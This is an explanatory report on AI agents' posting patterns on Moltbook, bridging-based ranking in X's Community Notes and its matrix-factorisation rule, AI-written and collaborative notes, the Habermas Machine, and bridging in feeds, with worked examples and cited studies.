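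Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) found narrowing in a longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June and analysed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They measured distance in meaning on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. The figures are for agents and Reddit users with at least eight weeks of activity.

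| Average distance | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Between one author's texts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| From a text to the closest texts by others | 0.32 | 0.50 |

During an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own texts fell by about 0.013 a week. The distance to other agents' texts fell by only 0.0024 a week, and when the researchers compared older and newer agents within the same week, they could not rule out that this decline was zero. Reddit users showed neither decline. Differences in length, genre or phrasing may account for part of the gap between agents and people.

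The two studies can both be right, because newcomers can keep a forum varied while each established agent repeats itself more. Li and colleagues looked at all posts during the first weeks, when many new agents were arriving, while Lai and colleagues followed the same agents over time.

Some agents stayed more varied than others. Lai and colleagues found that 12.7 per cent of agents ranked in the top fifth both for the variety of their own texts and for their distance from other agents. This ranking compares agents only with each other, and even the most varied tenth of agents' weekly output was about as varied as the least varied tenth of Reddit users'.

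Much of the activity on Moltbook also came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate how much from the timing of posts during the first two weeks. Agents normally wake on a schedule, such as every four hours, but a person can prompt one at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average, and takes a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1. The other 29.9 per cent were unclear.

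The main check on this method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits Li's reading, but an outage can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with nineteen gaps of 4 hours between posts and one of 48 hours would score above 1.5, so the method could overstate human influence unless the calculation excludes the outage.

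*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that regularly defends one position every four hours may be following such a file rather than expressing opinions of its own, much like the committed agents in the experiments.

A few owners can create what looks like a large group. Li cites a security company's finding that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in Li's data. Their share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened. The top 10 per cent of agents received almost half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). None of these studies tested whether such accounts changed other agents' positions, but the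 naming game suggests that the number of agents would be a poor guide to their influence.

Owners can also add variety. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 whose agents were more distinctive than average. Among owners of agents with more varied output, 69 per cent judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. One owner broadened his agent's subject from food prices to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another had long discussions with his agent about books and culture. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign owners to these habits, so something else may have kept the agents varied.

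## Ranking and drafting for agreement across camps on platforms

A system that simply counts votes favours large camps, and it also lets a few people make a position look popular by running thousands of accounts, as owners on Moltbook could. Bridging-based ranking tries to remove both advantages by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets support from more than one side.

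### How a note gets shown

X doesn't ask contributors which side they are on. Its software works this out from their ratings, using the same matrix factorisation with which recommender systems predict clicks. It counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that person $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\, g_n .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $h_u$ is the rater effect (how generous this person usually is) and $i_n$ is the note effect. The last term represents shared viewpoint. The software places every rater and every note on a line, at $f_u$ and $g_n$, and their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero. A recommender system would use this term to find notes that suit each reader. Community Notes uses it to set aside praise that comes from a shared viewpoint, and judges the note by its note effect. X shows a note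 if this effect is at least 0.4, according to the summary of X's rules in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose 100 people rate three notes. Ninety belong to one camp, at −1 on the line, and ten to the other, at +1. The general average is 0.3 and all the rater effects are zero.

| Note | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Plain average | Note effect | Shown |
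|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by the larger camp only | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | No |
| Liked by the smaller camp only | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| Liked moderately by both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the first note, the formula gives $0.3+i-g=1$ for the larger camp and $0.3+i+g=0$ for the smaller one, so $i=0.2$ and $g=-0.5$. The note effect $i$ depends on the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, not on the camps' sizes. A simple vote would have ranked the first note highest.

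The real calculation also penalises large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives a penalty of 0.15 for note effects and 0.03 for positions on the line. These penalties barely change the table, but they matter when one camp doesn't rate a note. If only the larger camp rates it, and everyone in that camp gives it a 1, the ratings could mean that the note is good or merely that it is partisan. The partisan explanation incurs a smaller penalty, so the note effect comes out at about 0.12 and X does not show the note. X also applies further tests, including a limit on how far from zero a note may lie on the line.

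### The smaller camp and the third camp

The rule stops the larger of two camps from winning just by having more members. The smaller camp can block a great deal, but its own viewpoint appears only if the larger camp finds it acceptable, as the second row of the table shows.

A third camp may not even be able to block a note. Suppose the two large camps have 45 members each, and ten other people disagree with both about something the line doesn't capture. The software places these ten near zero because they side with neither camp. If both large camps rate a note at 0.8 and all ten of the others rate it at 0, the note effect is 0.42, so X shows the note. The ten have counted as ten ordinary votes. If they object to most notes, the software may also treat them as harsh raters and discount their objections through the rater effect. Both results are inferences from the formula, not measurements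 of a real third camp.

Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence that a single line leaves something out when they refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings and allowed it more lines. A second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 per cent, while a third reduced it by only 0.3 per cent. They interpreted the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X had shown 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it.

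The hidden notes also had low note effects in the two-line model, so the current threshold would have excluded them anyway. Some may also be poor, so this gap doesn't prove that X is hiding good notes because its model is too simple. But the single-line model loses the information that people at one end of the second line found these notes helpful, and using that information would require a new rule. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement on both lines would be stricter than the present system, while accepting agreement on either would be more permissive.

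Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, defend using a single dimension. They note that one dimension explains over 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that extra dimensions may fit noise because a typical rater scores fewer than 1 per cent of all notes. The concern about noise is reasonable, but Andreou and Sirivianos tested for it. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the two-dimensional model predicted no better than one with no dimensions. Congress is also a poor guide to X, because its members vote with their parties and the raters on X come from many countries.

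### Notes that stay hidden

In the June 2026 data, X had shown 10.85 per cent of the notes that had at least five ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos report rates of 27.2 per cent for notes about scams, 9.0 per cent for COVID and vaccines, 7.4 per cent for elections, 6.7 per cent for immigration and 6.3 per cent for Israel and Gaza. In October 2026, eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported on a study in which the system did not flag the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections.

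Many hidden notes are wrong or unnecessary and should stay hidden. But an accurate note that one camp dislikes also stays hidden, and readers can't tell whether nobody challenged the post or someone did but didn't win support from both camps.

Speakers of small languages face a different obstacle, which is a shortage of raters. X showed only 7.76 per cent of Greek-language notes, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68 per cent, slightly above the overall rate. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below it. More raters would therefore help most of these communities more than a new formula would.

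The programme also scores its raters, which may put pressure on those in the minority. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost points depending on whether their ratings match the final verdict on a note, and newcomers need enough points before they can write notes. Someone who expects a note to succeed therefore has a reason to rate it helpful whatever they think of it, much like the agents that stated the majority's answer in public.

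Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs of this. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after it, the correlation between their ratings and the viewpoint term fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. These findings are observational. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk took over the company in late October 2022, so the scoring of raters may not be the only cause.

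Their proposed remedy gives more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable, even if they regularly disagree with the majority. In a test on past data, it cut the median prediction error by 28 per cent. Goyal and colleagues instead give more weight to raters whose scores follow the estimated quality of notes, and their method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. Both remedies first subtract the part of each rating that the rater's position on the single line explains. A third camp's consistent objections could therefore look like erratic behaviour or indifference to quality, and its members could lose influence. This too is an inference that neither paper tests.

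### When AI systems write the notes

X began accepting notes from AI systems in September 2025. Developers can build programs that receive posts users have flagged and propose notes on them, but human contributors still rate every note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86 per cent between early September 2025 and late September 2026. They work on Community Notes for its owner and built the largest of these programs, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed. DiResta (2026) says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

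Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, because no human had proposed a note on 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note. However, people may not have written one because an AI note was already there. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time.

Their figures suggest that AI notes have partly replaced human ones. Suppose X showed 100 notes a day before the change and 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52 per cent, all other writers produced about 89 notes, and some of those came from other AI systems. X would then be showing at least 11 per cent fewer human notes than before. This estimate combines a June share with a September total, and people may have been writing fewer notes anyway.

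Past ratings shape what the Community Writer proposes. X trained one of its two writing models on notes that people had found helpful. A filter compares each draft with the 100 most recent successes and 100 recent failures, and another model can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. X also sets each AI writer's daily limit according to its recent record, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of all its notes. A record of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

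These measures spare volunteers from rating notes that have little chance of success. They also create a feedback loop that could steer AI writers towards subjects on which the camps already agree and towards wording that has worked before. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warned that AI notes might converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style and crowd out more expressive human writers.

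The best evidence on sources and wording comes from Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 35.8 words | 26.9 words |
| Citations of Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Citations of the BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
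| Citations of posts on X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Critical raters who called the note argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical raters who called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI writer relied more on established news organisations, and raters found its language more neutral. It is unclear whether its sources were also less varied. The shares of the ten most cited sites add up to about 45 per cent for the AI notes and 41 per cent for the human ones, a small difference. But a count of sites probably understates the variety of the human sources, because posts on X come from many people while Reuters articles come from one organisation. Li and Bakker did not measure how much the AI notes resembled one another, and other AI writers may behave differently.

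On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. AI notes may therefore be moving the programme towards what the centre and the left find helpful. The preference for established news outlets is a possible reason, though Li and Bakker did not test this.

In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions written up to May. The system adopted 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement. That may be right for a fact-check, but a tool that drafted political statements in the same way would filter out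 much of what people disagree about.

Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. The collaborative notes also had few raters, with a median of five. But about three-quarters of the posts they covered had no other note.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, writes a new text that a group can endorse, whereas Community Notes chooses among competing texts. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion.

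Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question, and one language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes, uses each person's written opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, and presents the winner. Members criticise this statement, and the system drafts and ranks revisions that take their criticisms into account.

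The voting step alone does not protect a minority. In a group of five, three people might rank a draft that states only their own side first, a compromise second and a draft for the other side last, while the other two rank them in the opposite order. The majority's draft then beats each of the others by three to two and wins, although the compromise was nobody's last choice. Bridging would have favoured the compromise. In the Habermas Machine, any protection for the two dissenters has to come from the drafting and the criticism.

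In the UK experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority more than its share, presumably because dissenters had more to criticise.

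The groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. A dissenting opinion can therefore get more space in the statement even as fewer people in the group hold it. If the dissenters gave way only because a fluent statement seemed to have dealt with their objection, the group has lost a viewpoint that its statement appears to take into account.

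Critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against the independent reasoning he valued. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. A designer who wanted to preserve disagreement could ask for two statements, one from each side, and have the group agree only that both are fair.

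The machine also gives participants no information, so it can't introduce a viewpoint that nobody in the group holds. Some people may refuse to take part, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* discusses research on participation and warns that certain groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups share an unusual opinion, even careful drafting will not include it.

*Habermolt* (2026) extends the idea behind the UK experiment. Participants in ordinary AI-mediated discussions still have to read, write and return as the debate develops, so *Habermolt* delegates this work to AI representatives. This could include people who have no time for meetings, but their opinions might weaken or disappear in the discussion, as positions assigned to agents in groups often did within a few rounds. A representative would need regular checks against the views of the person it speaks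 for.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a method for Community Notes in which a language model reads the existing notes on a post, writes several new ones and tests them on a simulated jury of diverse raters. In evaluations, contributors found the winning note more helpful than the best human-written note. But the jury is built from past ratings and can represent only the kinds of disagreement its model has learned, so a third camp might be missing from the jury too.

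### Bridging in whole feeds

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted versions of Community Notes. In 2023, Ovadya and Thorburn proposed that platforms use bridging much more widely, including in recommender systems. A feed would then favour posts that opposing camps both value, instead of posts that draw the most clicks.

Bridging could still leave out minority viewpoints, as the example of the news site with one front-page slot shows. Articles A and B each appealed to one group and drew clicks from only 10 per cent of the other. If the site ranks articles by the lower of the two groups' click rates, a simple form of bridging, both score 10. An article that 30 per cent of each group would click on beats them both, even though it draws only 30 clicks compared with A's 46. The majority no longer controls the slot, but the minority's article still doesn't appear, and neither does the majority's.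 Bridging suits a label that everyone will see under a post, but it is riskier as the only rule for a feed, where people could otherwise find arguments that most others reject.

Researchers can test such rules without a platform's help. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes browser extensions that reorder people's real feeds, and an experiment in which users ranked posts by 78 values, such as wisdom. These studies show how a field trial could work, but they did not test bridging or its effect on rare opinions. A useful trial would record which positions disappeared from people's feeds as well as whether users became less hostile.

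Other tools show several positions instead of looking for a single winner. Pol.is, which *Habermolt* discusses alongside the Habermas Machine, has participants vote on statements and groups people by their votes, so that everyone can see the camps. Fish and colleagues proposed in 2025 to choose a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. In a set of ten, a position shared by a tenth of the participants would have a claim to one statement even if everyone else rejected it. A position held by one person in a hundred would need a much longer list, which readers might not finish.
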